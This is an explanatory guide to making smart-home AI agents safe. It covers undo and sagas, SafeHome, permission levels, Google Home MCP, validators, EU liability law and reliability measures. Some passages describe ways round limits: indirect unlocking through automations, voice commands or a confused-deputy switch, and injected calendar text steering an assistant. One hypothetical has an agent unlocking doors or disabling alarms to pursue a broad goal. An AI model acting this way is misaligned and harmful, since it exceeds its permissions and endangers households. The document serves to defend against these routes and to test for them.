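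Mavrina and colleagues describe a similar finding from Cho and Rader's 2020 study of Google Home. The assistant's usual reply, that it couldn't help with that yet, gave people the fewest clues, while unrelated answers gave them more.

When the device is an oven, acting on a misunderstanding is a poor way to show people what the agent understood. The agent can say it instead, for example "I understood 'oven to 220 degrees'. Is that right?" Beneteau suggests that an assistant should repeat what it understood whenever it is less than 60% certain, but this threshold is untested, and language models are poor at estimating their own certainty. Checking the request against the devices in the home would be a more reliable way to decide when to ask.

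If a device fails, the agent should tell the person which parts of the request worked, which didn't, and what to do next. If it only says "Something went wrong," the person has to walk around the house to check. Saying "The hallway lamp is off, but the kitchen lamp isn't responding. Try its wall switch" takes three seconds longer, but the person no longer has to check every device.

The agent should give a cause only if the platform has reported one, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. Alexa Plus gave Tuohy a different reason almost every time it failed to make her coffee, which is worse than giving no reason because each reason suggests a different repair. If the platform returns an error code for an expired account, software can attach a fixed explanation and tell the person that repeating the command won't help.

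### Which actions can be reversed

Once the person and the agent agree on what went wrong, the home may still be in the wrong state. Rollback means restoring the state that held before an action or group of actions. How well it works depends on the device:

| Mistake | What the agent can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off the wrong lamp | Restore its brightness and colour | A few seconds of darkness |
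| Heated the wrong room | Restore the old target temperature | A warm room that cools slowly, and the energy used |
| Started the vacuum during a call | Send it back to its dock | The interruption |
| Brewed an unwanted coffee | Nothing useful | The coffee |
| Unlocked the door | Lock it again | Anyone or anything that went through it |

Turning on a lamp can be exactly reversed for most purposes. Heating a room can't, so the agent needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the earlier one. For example, it could turn on the air conditioning, though many people would rather let the room cool by itself than pay for cooling as well as heating. Brewing coffee is irreversible, and so is opening a door, because closing it doesn't undo what happened while it was open.

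Device settings may not show whether a mistake has been fully undone. A lock that is unlocked and then relocked reports the same state as before, so a program that compares only settings will conclude that the undo worked. The agent should tell the household how long the door was unlocked, since only a person can check the house.

Whether a mistake can be undone can also depend on how quickly it is noticed. An oven that has been on for ten seconds is barely warm, but after half an hour it may have ruined whatever was inside.

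### Compensating actions in databases

The idea of compensating actions comes from databases. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem dealt with long-running transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies either completely or not at all. Databases usually lock the records a transaction uses, so one that runs for hours can delay others that need the same records.

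Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction releases its locks as soon as it finishes, and the programmer supplies a compensating transaction for it. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first steps, in that order. It can instead retry from a saved point and continue.

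Compensation reverses the effect of one action while keeping changes that others have made since. Suppose a saga books one seat on a flight that already has 50 bookings, and another customer then books a seat, making 52. To cancel the saga's booking, the system has to subtract one, leaving 51. Restoring the original count of 50 would also erase the other customer's booking.

A home agent has to solve the same problem when someone changes a lamp between the original command and the undo. It also needs to undo steps in a sensible order. If it closed a window and then turned on the air conditioning, it should turn off the air conditioning before it opens the window.

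### How SafeHome runs routines

*Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which later appeared at the EuroSys 2021 conference, applied ideas from databases to smart homes. SafeHome is a program that runs on a hub in the home and controls how routines start, overlap and fail, without requiring changes to the devices.

One problem is that routines can conflict. In an example from Ahsan and colleagues, a routine runs at 11 p.m. every Monday to open the garage, send a robotic bin out to the driveway and close the garage. If someone going to bed starts a "good night" routine at about the same time, and that routine also closes the garage, the door could come down on the bin. Ahsan and colleagues also ran two routines on real smart plugs and lights, one to turn everything on and the other to turn everything off. When the routines started close together, some devices could end up on and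 others off, which neither routine called for.

SafeHome guarantees that the final result matches what would have happened if the routines had run one after another, in some order. Its designers call the different ways of achieving this visibility models, because they differ in how much disorder people may see along the way. The table compares them with weak visibility, their name for what most homes do now:

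| Model | What can run together | Wait before a routine starts | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak visibility | Any routines | Short | Can be a mixture |
| Global strict visibility | Only one routine at a time | Long | Matches some order |
| Partitioned strict visibility | Routines that share no devices | Long only if routines conflict | Matches some order |
| Eventual visibility | Routines that share devices, if the final result will be correct | Short | Matches some order |

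Suppose two people start the same breakfast routine, which takes four minutes to make coffee and then five to make pancakes. Both strict models finish one breakfast before starting the next, so they take 18 minutes. Eventual visibility starts the second coffee while the first pancakes are cooking and finishes both breakfasts in 14 minutes. Global strict visibility can still be the right choice in a home where running the dishwasher and dryer together would cut the power.

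To prevent conflicts, SafeHome gives each device a virtual lock, a record of which routine may use it. A routine reserves all its devices when it starts, but it can lend another routine a device it doesn't need yet or has finished using. When the researchers turned lending off, routines took 3 to 5.5 times as long.

### All or nothing, with exceptions

SafeHome also guarantees that a routine either completes or aborts. If it aborts, SafeHome rolls back the commands that ran and tells the user. Without this guarantee, if a routine closes a window and turns on the air conditioning, and the window jams, the air conditioning would run with the window open.

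Ahsan and colleagues made exceptions for physical devices. A user can mark each command as "must" or "best-effort". In their routine for leaving home, turning off the lights is best-effort and locking the door is a must, so an unresponsive light doesn't stop the door from locking. If a "must" command fails, the routine aborts. Some actions, such as watering a lawn, can't be reversed by any command. For these, SafeHome restores the device's earlier setting, such as turning the sprinklers off, or runs an undo procedure that the user has supplied.

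The timing of a failure also matters. If the window closes and then loses its connection, eventual visibility lets the cooling routine finish, because the result is the same as if the connection had failed after the routine ended. Partitioned strict visibility aborts the routine if the window is still offline at the end, and global strict visibility aborts it even if the window has recovered. Eventual visibility seems the most sensible here, since a closed window keeps cool air in whether or not the hub can reach it.

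### What the guarantees cost

The researchers tested SafeHome in simulated scenarios based on records from three real homes and two public collections of smart home programs. In the busiest home scenario, four family members started 29 routines on 31 devices over 25 minutes. Eventual visibility took about as long as weak visibility, and its median time was 16 times better than global strict visibility's. Eventual visibility was slowest relative to weak visibility in a simulated factory, where its median time was 23% longer.

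Eventual visibility allows temporary disorder, because one routine can change a device while another routine that used it is still running. A light that someone has just asked for may briefly go off. Partitioned strict visibility avoids this but did poorly when one long routine held up the others. Compared with running routines one at a time, it cut the time of the slower routines by only 11% in a simulated party but by 77% in the morning scenario.

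When a quarter of the devices failed at random moments, eventual visibility aborted more routines than the strict models, because it ran more of them at once. But it rolled back the smallest share of each aborted routine's commands. This seems a good compromise, because people in the room see every reversal.

Nobody lived with SafeHome during these tests, so they don't show how much temporary disorder a family would tolerate. SafeHome contacts each device every second and marks it as failed if it doesn't reply within a tenth of a second. That suits a smart plug, but a battery-powered lock that sleeps between messages could be marked as failed most of the time.

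SafeHome requires a list of all the devices in a routine at the start, but a language model agent may choose each call only after reading the result of the last. A builder can have the agent write a full plan before it changes anything, at least for requests that involve several devices. The platform can then reserve the devices and check the plan for conflicts.

### Undo for language model agents

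Researchers have also been building undo into agents that work with software. *GoEX* (2024) proposed "post-facto LLM validation", in which people check an agent's actions after it has carried them out. The system runs the model's code and tool calls, and it offers both undo and damage confinement, which limits how much harm an action can do.

Later systems apply undo to longer tasks. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) brought sagas to groups of language model agents that plan together, and added independent checks because models are unreliable at checking themselves. *STRATUS* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud services. If a repair leaves the service worse than before, the system undoes it before trying another.

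A home agent can use several of these ideas. It can record each change along with the command that would reverse it. Home devices accept few commands, so a builder can write most of the reversals in advance instead of having the model invent them after something goes wrong. The agent can also use damage confinement. For example, the rule that lets it change the heating freely only between 17 and 22 degrees limits the harm from a mistake even if nobody notices it.

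Other methods depend on saved copies, test versions, or locks, which homes lack. Software can restore a folder from a saved copy, but an agent can't restore a room's temperature that way. A vacuum has no test version on which to try a command first, as a programmer would try a code change. An agent also can't stop a child from pressing a light switch during a repair, the way a company can block other programs from changing a cloud service.

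Checking afterwards also requires someone to notice the result. People see at once when an agent switches the wrong lamp, but they might not discover a mistake with the heating in a holiday home until the bill arrives.

### A lock that jams on the way out

At 8:00, someone says "I'm leaving" and goes out. The agent runs a routine that turns off the lights, lowers the thermostat from 21 to 16°C, starts the vacuum and locks the front door. The first three steps work, but then the lock reports that its bolt has jammed. The agent has four options:

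| Response | Lights | Thermostat | Vacuum | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry the lock | Off | 16°C | Cleaning | Locked if the retry works |
| Stop | Off | 16°C | Paused | Unlocked |
| Keep the partial result | Off | 16°C | Cleaning | Unlocked |
| Undo everything | As before | 21°C | Back to its dock | Unlocked |

The agent should retry first, because "lock" is safe to repeat and the person may have been slow to close the door. It shouldn't retry more than once or twice, since running the motor against a stuck bolt drains the battery and could damage the lock.

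If the retry fails, undoing everything is probably the worst choice. The door would still be unlocked, and the home would be lit and heated with nobody in it. A strict all-or-nothing rule would do this if locking the door were marked as a "must" command. The rule suits the window and the air conditioning, because cooling a room makes little sense with the window open, but turning off the lights is worthwhile whether or not the door locks.

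The agent should leave the lights off and the heating low, and alert the person at once, while they are still nearby. The message could be "The front door didn't lock. Everything else is done." If they don't respond, the agent can alert another member of the household. Stopping the vacuum is optional, but makes sense if the door may be ajar and there is a cat.

A different order would have avoided part of the problem. The agent could have waited until a sensor showed that the door was closed, locked it, and then started the vacuum and lowered the heating. In general, a routine should first run the steps that others depend on and leave those that are hard to reverse until last. The builder should also mark which steps belong together, so that one failure doesn't undo unrelated work.

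### Undoing without overwriting

The person comes back at 8:10, frees the bolt and decides to work from home. They say, "Undo that." Meanwhile, their partner has turned the hallway lamp back on at full brightness. The agent can respond correctly if the platform kept a log like this:

| Device | Before the routine | Set by the routine | State at 8:10 | What undo should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway lamp | On, 40% | Off | On, 100% | Leave it alone |
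| Kitchen lamp | On, 80% | Off | Off | Set it to 80% |
| Bedroom lamp | Off | Off | Off | Leave it off |
| Thermostat | 21°C | 16°C | 16°C | Set it to 21°C |
| Vacuum | In its dock | Cleaning | Cleaning | Send it to its dock |
| Front door | Unlocked | Locked, but failed | Unlocked | Leave it alone |

To undo "turn off all the lights", an agent needs the earlier values for each lamp. The opposite command, "turn on all the lights", would include the bedroom lamp and wake anyone asleep there. The log should also record each lamp's brightness and colour, because otherwise a lamp could come back on at full brightness at night.

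The agent can't simply restore every old value, because setting the hallway lamp back to 40% would undo the partner's choice along with the agent's. The simplest safeguard is to restore a device only if it still has the setting the routine gave it. The hallway lamp no longer does, so the agent leaves it alone and can mention this in its reply.

SafeHome has a similar safeguard. When it aborts a routine, it doesn't roll back a device that another routine has since taken over. But it infers a device's current state from its own record of routines, without querying the device. Ahsan and colleagues don't discuss changes that people make by hand, and a record of routines alone would miss the partner's use of a wall switch. An agent in a real home should therefore read the device's state again before it undoes anything.

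Comparing settings can still fail. If the partner turned the kitchen lamp on and then off again after the routine ran, the lamp's setting would match the one the routine left, and undo would turn it on against the partner's wishes. To catch this, the platform has to record each change it sees, with its time and, if known, its source. Some devices also report values slightly different from those they received, so the comparison should ignore small differences, such as 79% instead of 80%.

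Ordinary software should keep the log and group changes by request, so that "undo that" reverses the whole routine and "put the heating back" reverses only the heating change. If the most recent request came from someone else in the home, the agent should say what it is about to undo.

An undo command needs the same protection as any other command. If the front door had locked properly and the vacuum had failed instead, a program that treated the lock like a lamp would have rolled back the routine by unlocking the door of an empty house. Software should exclude locks and alarms from automatic rollback and require a PIN before unlocking the door for anyone who says "undo that."

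Old values also go out of date. At 8:10, the person wants the thermostat restored to 21°C. By midnight, the heating schedule may be set to 17°C, and returning to the schedule would be better than restoring the morning's setting. A builder can make undo expire after about an hour. After that, the agent should describe the changes it would make and ask before making them.

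## Deciding which actions to delegate

Confirmation questions and undo commands don't make every action safe to delegate, so a household or builder has to decide beforehand which abilities the agent should have at all.

People can easily skip deciding which actions to delegate by connecting an agent to everything in the home and giving it a broad goal. *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), an essay about restricting agents, gives the hypothetical example of "Make the house comfortable." An agent might reasonably adjust the heating and close the blinds. But if it also has tools for the locks and the alarm, the goal doesn't rule out unlocking a door to let in air or disabling an alarm that seems to get in the way. The example resembles the unwanted door lock command that IoTGPT added to an energy-saving request.

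### Five questions about each action

It is best to sort actions instead of devices, because locking a door and unlocking it carry different risks, as do heating a room to 20 degrees and heating it to 30. For each action, imagine that the agent does it by mistake at a bad moment, and ask:

1. What is the worst thing that could realistically happen?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Who would it affect, and have they agreed to let an agent do this?
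4. Will someone be there to step in?
5. How long would it take anyone to notice?

The answers lead to one of five levels. At the first four, the agent can act freely, act and report what it did, ask before acting, or only suggest the action for a person to carry out. At the fifth, it has no access and can't send the command.

An agent should have no access to an action if a mistake could kill or badly injure someone before anyone could step in. Otherwise, if the action is safe only under conditions the agent can't check, such as who is standing outside a door it would unlock, the agent should only suggest it. If a mistake could do lasting harm but a person would spot it when asked a short question, the agent should ask first. It can do anything else without asking, and should report what it did unless the person who made the request can already see the result.

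| Action | Worst likely result | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected | When someone would notice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch a lamp in the same room | A moment in the dark | Yes | People in the room | At once | Act freely |
| Set the thermostat between 17 and 22°C | Discomfort, wasted energy | Mostly | Everyone at home | Within hours, or weeks if the home is empty | Act and report |
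| Start the oven | A fire | No | Everyone in the building | Within minutes if someone is in the kitchen | Ask first if someone is in the kitchen, otherwise suggest only |
| Open or close the garage door | A theft, or a damaged car | No | The household and anyone in the doorway | At once if someone is watching | Ask first |
| Lock the front door | Someone shut outside | Yes | Anyone without a key | When they try the door | Act and report |
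| Unlock the front door | An intruder | No | Everyone at home | Perhaps not for hours | Suggest only |
| Change the dose on an insulin pump | Death | No | The patient | Perhaps too late | No access |

These levels are a starting point, and some depend on other protections. "Ask first" is enough for closing a garage door only if the door has a working sensor that stops it from hitting someone. "Suggest only" suits a front door when a household assistant can't tell who is asking, but the level could move up to "ask first" if the lock maker's software checks a PIN.

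How long a mistake goes unnoticed can matter more than the action itself. Suppose a wrong heating setting wastes 50 cents an hour. The mistake costs 50 cents if someone at home notices after an hour, but $168 in an empty holiday home where nobody notices for two weeks. An agent looking after the empty home should ask before it raises the heating, while in an occupied home it would only need to report the change briefly.

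The type of device can also be misleading. A smart plug looks the same to an agent whether it powers a reading lamp, a pet lizard's heat lamp or an oxygen concentrator. Someone who says "turn everything off" at bedtime doesn't want the oxygen concentrator turned off. Keeping medical equipment off smart plugs is safest, and the owner should label any other plug that must stay on and block the agent from controlling it.

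A strict rule for locks has a drawback for people who have trouble walking, who may benefit more from voice unlocking than from anything else the agent can do. For them, voice unlocking with a PIN or phone approval may well be worth the remaining risk. Other households can often get the convenience another way. Google has begun a public preview of digital keys for compatible locks and Android phones. According to HelenTech's *Google Home、Google ウォレットへのホームキー追加や Gemini の聞き返し改善など多数更新* (2026), the owner can tap the phone on the lock or have the door unlock as they approach. Both methods provide evidence that the phone is nearby, which a request to an agent doesn't.

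### Google Home MCP

On 16 September 2026, Google began letting other companies' agents control devices in its customers' homes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that any agent that supports MCP can connect. Google's examples include OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, and Anthropic's Claude. A connected agent can access every device in the home and the home's event history, but it can't unlock doors.

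Google's developer news page, *What's new*, promises that Home MCP lets personal agents interact with a home "safely". But the setup guide, which Constantin quotes, warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. The warning is the better guide for a household, because Google can block a command on its own servers but doesn't control how another company's model decides which lamp, thermostat or speaker to use.

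Home MCP is in early access, which requires a $20-a-month subscription and is available only in the United States and in English. The owner has to create a Google Cloud project and set up credentials, and Google suggests having the agent do this. An agent that configures its own access could request more than it needs, so the owner should check the permissions before approving them.

A household also has to decide what information an agent can read. An agent with access to the event history can count loads of laundry, which is harmless, but it can also work out when the house is usually empty. An agent that only manages the lights doesn't need camera footage.

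### Could an automation do what the agent can't?

Keverenge reported that by November, Home MCP's early-access tools also let personal agents create and update automations. An agent that can't unlock a door might be able to write a rule that unlocks it later.

Google's published notes suggest caution about risky actions. In January 2026, Google let automations arm a security system but not disarm it ("no disarm yet"). It also let them start some washers, dryers and coffee machines, but not ovens. None of the new automation actions in its notes from January to early March unlocks a door. However, those notes describe the editor in Google's own app and don't cover which actions an outside agent can put in a rule.

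Even if an agent can't write "unlock" into a rule, it might still be able to unlock a door indirectly. Google's editor has an action called "Ask Google", which sends a custom command to a voice assistant device as if someone had spoken it. If agents can use that action, a rule could send the assistant a command to unlock the door. Google requires lock makers to demand a PIN for voice unlocking, so the command should fail, but because of the lock maker's software rather than the ban in Home MCP.

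An agent might also change when an existing rule runs. Suppose a Home Assistant rule unlocks the back door when a virtual switch called "Guest arriving" turns on, and the switch is also available in Google Home. An agent that turns on the switch through Google Home will unlock the door without sending an unlock command. In this case, Home Assistant is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

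The platform can prevent much of this by checking permissions at the lock, whichever route the command takes. Each rule should carry the permissions of whoever created or last changed it, and the platform should check them when it stores the rule and again when the rule runs. The platform can't trace a command through another company's system, so the owner should look for switches that trigger rules in such systems and block the agent from using them.

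Owners and evaluators can use a spare lock on a desk to test whether a platform blocks an agent from unlocking doors. They can ask the agent to unlock the lock directly, and then to create a rule that unlocks it in five minutes. They should also ask the agent to edit a rule that already unlocks it, and to operate a switch that triggers such a rule. The agent's refusal isn't enough to pass, because another model might agree. The test should send the forbidden command without the model and check that the platform rejects it.

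Automations can now start when a camera detects something the owner has described in ordinary words. Google's examples include "Raccoon near trash bin" and "Car door left open". A model has to judge whether the picture matches the description, and a stranger can stage many such events from the pavement, so a rule like this can safely turn on a porch light but shouldn't open a garage.

Finally, a rule may keep running after the agent that wrote it is disconnected. According to Google's *Home APIs enabling all developers to build for the home*, users can revoke an app's access at any time from the Google Home app. Anyone who disconnects an agent should also check the list of automations and delete any they no longer want.

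### Limits outside the model

Researchers have shown that text from outside the home, such as a calendar invitation, can make an assistant operate devices. A limit set in ordinary software or in the device itself still works when such text has misled the model.

| Limit | Example | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for each device | The agent can use lamps but not locks | An unlocked door | The wrong lamp |
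| Permitted range | Heating stays between 17 and 22°C | 35°C in a bedroom | 22°C in an empty house |
| Rate limit | The garage door moves at most once in five minutes | A door that keeps opening and closing | One wrong opening |
| Fixed-rule validation | Software rejects values that the device can't accept | 350 degrees sent to a Celsius oven | 200°C when the recipe meant 200°F |
| Hardware interlock | A sensor stops the garage door | A door closing on a car | A door opening for a thief |
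| Manual override | A wall switch | Anything a person notices in time | Anything nobody notices |

*Childproofing the Control Plane* proposes writing permissions in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. A household could permit changes to the lights, permit heating between 17 and 22 degrees, and forbid unlocking. If the household later bought a smart oven, the agent couldn't use it until someone wrote a rule permitting that, which is a good default for a home that gains devices over time.

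By contrast, Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, which explains how to connect an outside agent such as Claude or ChatGPT, recommends an address that gives the agent every set of tools, including any added later. One of these sets lets the agent read all logs and history and perform any action in the system. The owner has to use an administrator account, but that only proves who made the connection and doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards.

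The owner can limit the agent to a narrower set of tools called Device control, which covers only the devices that the owner has made available to voice assistants. The owner can also make the main address read-only, so that the agent can see the home but not change it. These settings apply only to the main address. Each set of tools also has its own address, which is never read-only, so making the main address read-only does not restrict an agent that uses one of the others. For most households, the simplest choice is to remove locks, alarms and the oven from the list of available devices and then give the agent the address for Device control.

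*Mesa-core*, a software library announced on Home Assistant's forum, adds a check between the agent and the devices. For each device and action, it returns whether the agent may proceed, must ask the user or may not proceed, along with the reason. In a test by its developers, the first server to use the library blocked 100% of actions on forbidden devices, while servers without it blocked 10% to 16%.

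The 100% result is expected of a working rule, since the software only has to look up whether a device is on the forbidden list. The low figure for the other servers is more informative because it suggests that an owner who merely connects an agent gets little protection, although the developers had an interest in showing this. The test doesn't measure how often people put the wrong devices on the list or whether the check also blocks useful actions.

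An agent can also gain permissions through an app that already has them. ClawHub's *Itsyhome Control* is an add-on that lets an agent control a home through the Itsyhome app, with all of the app's existing access. A security scan flagged the add-on because its instructions have the agent act first and confirm with the user afterwards, even for locks and garage doors. The scan recommends explicit approval before unlocking doors, opening garages, changing thermostats or running scenes. Approval is right for the doors, but it is better to let the agent adjust the thermostat freely within a permitted range.

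### What a fixed-rule validator can catch

A validator is ordinary software that examines each tool call before it reaches a device. It can check that the device exists and accepts the command, that the value is in range, and that the agent has permission. If a check fails, the validator should return the reason to the model, as SimuHome did in its error messages.

Suppose a model takes a baking temperature of 350 degrees from an American recipe and sends 350 to an oven that uses Celsius and goes up to 275. The validator rejects the call, and the model can convert the number to about 177. But if the recipe gives 200°F (about 93°C) for keeping a dish warm and the model sends 200, the call will pass because 200°C is a normal baking temperature. Requiring the model to include the unit in every call would help only if it reads the recipe correctly.

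A validator also doesn't check whether a call serves its purpose. It would have passed GPT-4.1's call to the living-room heat pump when the kitchen was cold, because the call was valid. A rule that compares rooms would have caught the mistake, but the builder has to think of such rules in advance, and each one can block something a person wants.

A second model can look for problems that no rule covers, but it will miss some, as Anthropic's automatic check for its coding agent did. A builder can combine fixed rules for actions that must never happen with a model check for actions that merely look odd.

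Rate limits restrict how often an agent can repeat a command. An agent stuck in a loop that sends a command every five seconds would send 5,760 in an eight-hour night. A limit of six an hour would let through 48, and the software could alert someone when the agent first reaches the limit. The limit shouldn't apply to commands that make things safer, such as turning off a heater or closing a leaking water valve.

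### Remote start and manual control

Appliance makers faced the problem of unattended operation long before language models. The 2010 edition of IEC 60335-1, the general international safety standard for household appliances, requires a person to set a control on the appliance to remote operation before anyone can start it from elsewhere. The appliance must show that it is in this mode, and its running time must be set in advance unless it stops by itself or can safely run continuously. Appliances that pose no hazard when operated remotely don't need the manual step.

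This rule supplies information that the agent lacks. Someone who presses "remote start" on an oven is standing in front of it and can see whether a plastic tray is inside. On many connected washing machines, opening the door turns remote start off again, so nobody can start the machine remotely after a child has climbed in or someone has added more clothes. An agent should read this setting before it promises anything. If remote start is off, it should say only "You'll need to press remote start on the oven."

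A smart plug can let the agent bypass these access levels. If someone plugs an old electric heater into one and leaves the heater's mechanical switch on, the agent can start it just by restoring the power, without anyone checking whether curtains are hanging over it. Such plugs belong at the "no access" level, even though they may appear to the agent as ordinary switches.

Google's Gemini for Home can preheat an oven by voice, but the January update didn't let automations start one. Google didn't explain the difference, but it makes sense because someone who speaks to a kitchen speaker is probably at home, while an automation may run in an empty house.

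Physical protections should work even if all the software fails. Since 1993, US law has required home garage door openers to protect people from entrapment. They usually do this with a sensor across the doorway and a motor that reverses when the door meets resistance. An oven has a cut-out that limits its temperature, and a good smart lock opens by hand from the inside. An agent should be unable to disable any of these protections.

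IEC 60335-1 also gives the controls on an appliance priority over remote ones. An agent needs a similar rule that lasts beyond a single command. Otherwise, if a person turns off a heater by hand, an agent whose goal is a warm room may turn it back on a minute later. Software should treat a manual change as the current instruction and keep the agent from reversing it until someone asks or a set period has passed.

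### When several people share the home

One person usually connects the agent, but it affects everyone in the home. Constantin describes one use that Google's early testers found for Home MCP, in which a parent asks what the children did when they got home and receives the video clips. A parent may have good reasons to check on a seven-year-old, but a teenager, a nanny or a lodger might object to an outside agent searching footage of them, and they may not know that one is connected.

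Google tells users that they are "always in control" because they must grant access and can withdraw it. That is true for the person who manages the account, but a partner who doesn't use the app has less control, and a guest has none. After a couple separates, the one who moves out can also have too much control, because an agent they keep connected may still let them change the heating or see when the other comes home.

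A household can start by setting permissions for each room. The person who sleeps in a bedroom should decide whether an agent may operate its lights and heating, even if someone else owns the account. In shared rooms, the household should usually follow the strictest reasonable preference for actions that are hard to undo. If one parent is happy for the agent to start the oven and the other isn't, the agent shouldn't start it. For lamps, that rule would give every resident a veto over trivial things, so the agent can follow the most recent request instead.

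For "act and report", someone must also decide who receives the report. If an agent turns down the heating because one person asked from work, a message to that person's phone doesn't inform the people at home, who feel the change. The agent can show the change on the thermostat or announce it through a speaker in the room. Spoken announcements also affect everyone who hears them. Home MCP, for example, lets an agent announce through a Google speaker that it has finished a long task. The household should be able to set quiet hours for these announcements.

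Everyone who lives in the home should be able to see which agents have access and pause them without the account owner's password. This gives people who never agreed to an agent a way to stop it. There is a small risk that someone will pause a useful rule, but a paused lighting rule is easy to restart.

### Who answers for a faulty action

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will cover products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive will still cover older ones. Both make manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if the injured person can't prove negligence. Lawyers disagreed about whether software by itself was a product under the old directive. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers.

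Several companies can be responsible for the same mistake by a home agent. If an agent starts an oven and causes a fire, the fault might lie with the agent's developer, the platform that passed on the command or the oven's maker. The new directive allows a claim against each company whose defective product caused the harm, so the agent's developer can no longer argue that it only supplied software. If more than one company is liable, the injured person can seek full compensation from any of them.

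The injured person still has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An occasional mistake doesn't automatically make an agent defective, but an agent that could start an oven without any check would be harder to defend. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if a company fails to do so, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Builders therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to keep records of each request, tool call, approval and device report.

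The directive does not cover many of the mistakes an agent can make in a home. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and loss of data, but not a large heating bill or a wasted evening. It covers damaged and destroyed property but does not mention theft, so a court might have to decide whether it applies to a burglary through a door the agent wrongly unlocked. An injured person may also receive less compensation if they were partly at fault, for instance by connecting an agent to a heater whose instructions forbid remote use.

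The new directive exempts free, open-source software that its developers supply outside any business, so someone who assembles a home system from volunteer projects could have nobody to claim against. A company that builds the same software into a product it sells is responsible for it. Google hasn't yet offered Home MCP in Europe, and no court has applied the directive to a home agent.

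## Measuring reliability and finding the cause of failures

A household that gives an agent 20 commands a day should expect a failure every two or three days, even if the agent carries out 98% of commands correctly. Builders need to measure how often the agent fails, and then work out which part of the system is responsible.

### What 98% means at home

If every command has the same chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of a day without failures is the success rate raised to the power of the number of commands that day. With a 98% success rate and 20 commands a day, that chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

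| Success per command | Faultless day (20 commands) | Faultless week (140 commands) | Average failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | Under 0.1% | 7 |
| 98% | 67% | 6% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 82% | 24% | 1.4 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 87% | 0.14 |

Raising the success rate from 98% to 99.9% adds less than two points to a benchmark score, but it makes weeks without a failure normal instead of rare.

Real failures aren't independent, so a home can be better or worse than the table suggests. At 98% reliability, a household that gives 20 commands a day has about 12 failures a month. If a service outage causes all 12 in one evening, the other 29 days have no failures. But if one of the daily commands is a coffee routine that never works, the average is 95% and every day has a failure. A builder can't tell from an average how the failures are distributed.

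### Succeeding on every try

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task on all of *k* tries. It is stricter than the more familiar pass@k, the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries. Pass@k can be used to judge a coding model because a programmer can run tests to find a good draft and discard the rest. When an agent controls devices in a home, every attempt takes effect, including the failed ones.

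In *τ-bench*, agents handle service requests from a customer simulated by a language model, and software checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 score on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those scores are out of date, but researchers still use the measure, for example in *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools.

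To estimate pass^k for one task, an evaluator runs the task *n* times and counts the successes. The estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* successful tries, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* tries from all *n*. If an agent succeeds 8 times out of 10 and *k* is 4, the estimate is 70 divided by 210, or 33%. The evaluator then averages the estimates across all tasks.

Pass^k can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of command. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind, while agent B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth.

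| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in four tries | 99.99% | 90% |
| Success on all four tries | 66% | 90% |

Agent B is easier to use, because people can learn to use a switch for the tenth command. It is also easier to fix, because a builder can reproduce the fault on the first attempt.

### How consistent current models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across both repeated tries and close variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

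The researchers selected hard questions by keeping only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how often a model fails on a typical easy question. The models also had no tools. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so consistency may be better for plain commands such as "turn on the kitchen light". But a rule that runs when a camera shows an open car door depends on interpreting images, where the models made most of their errors.

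Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents that do use tools. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and defined twelve measures under four headings:

| Heading | What it covers | What it would mean at home |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Getting the same result from the same request | "Turn off the kitchen" works on Monday and on Tuesday |
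| Robustness | Coping with new wording, tool errors and changed data formats | The agent still works after a lamp maker renames a setting |
| Predictability | Knowing when a task is likely to fail | The agent is less confident about the commands it gets wrong |
| Safety | Breaking rules rarely, and without serious harm | A mistake affects a lamp and not a lock |

The study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from *τ-bench*, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger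 ones.

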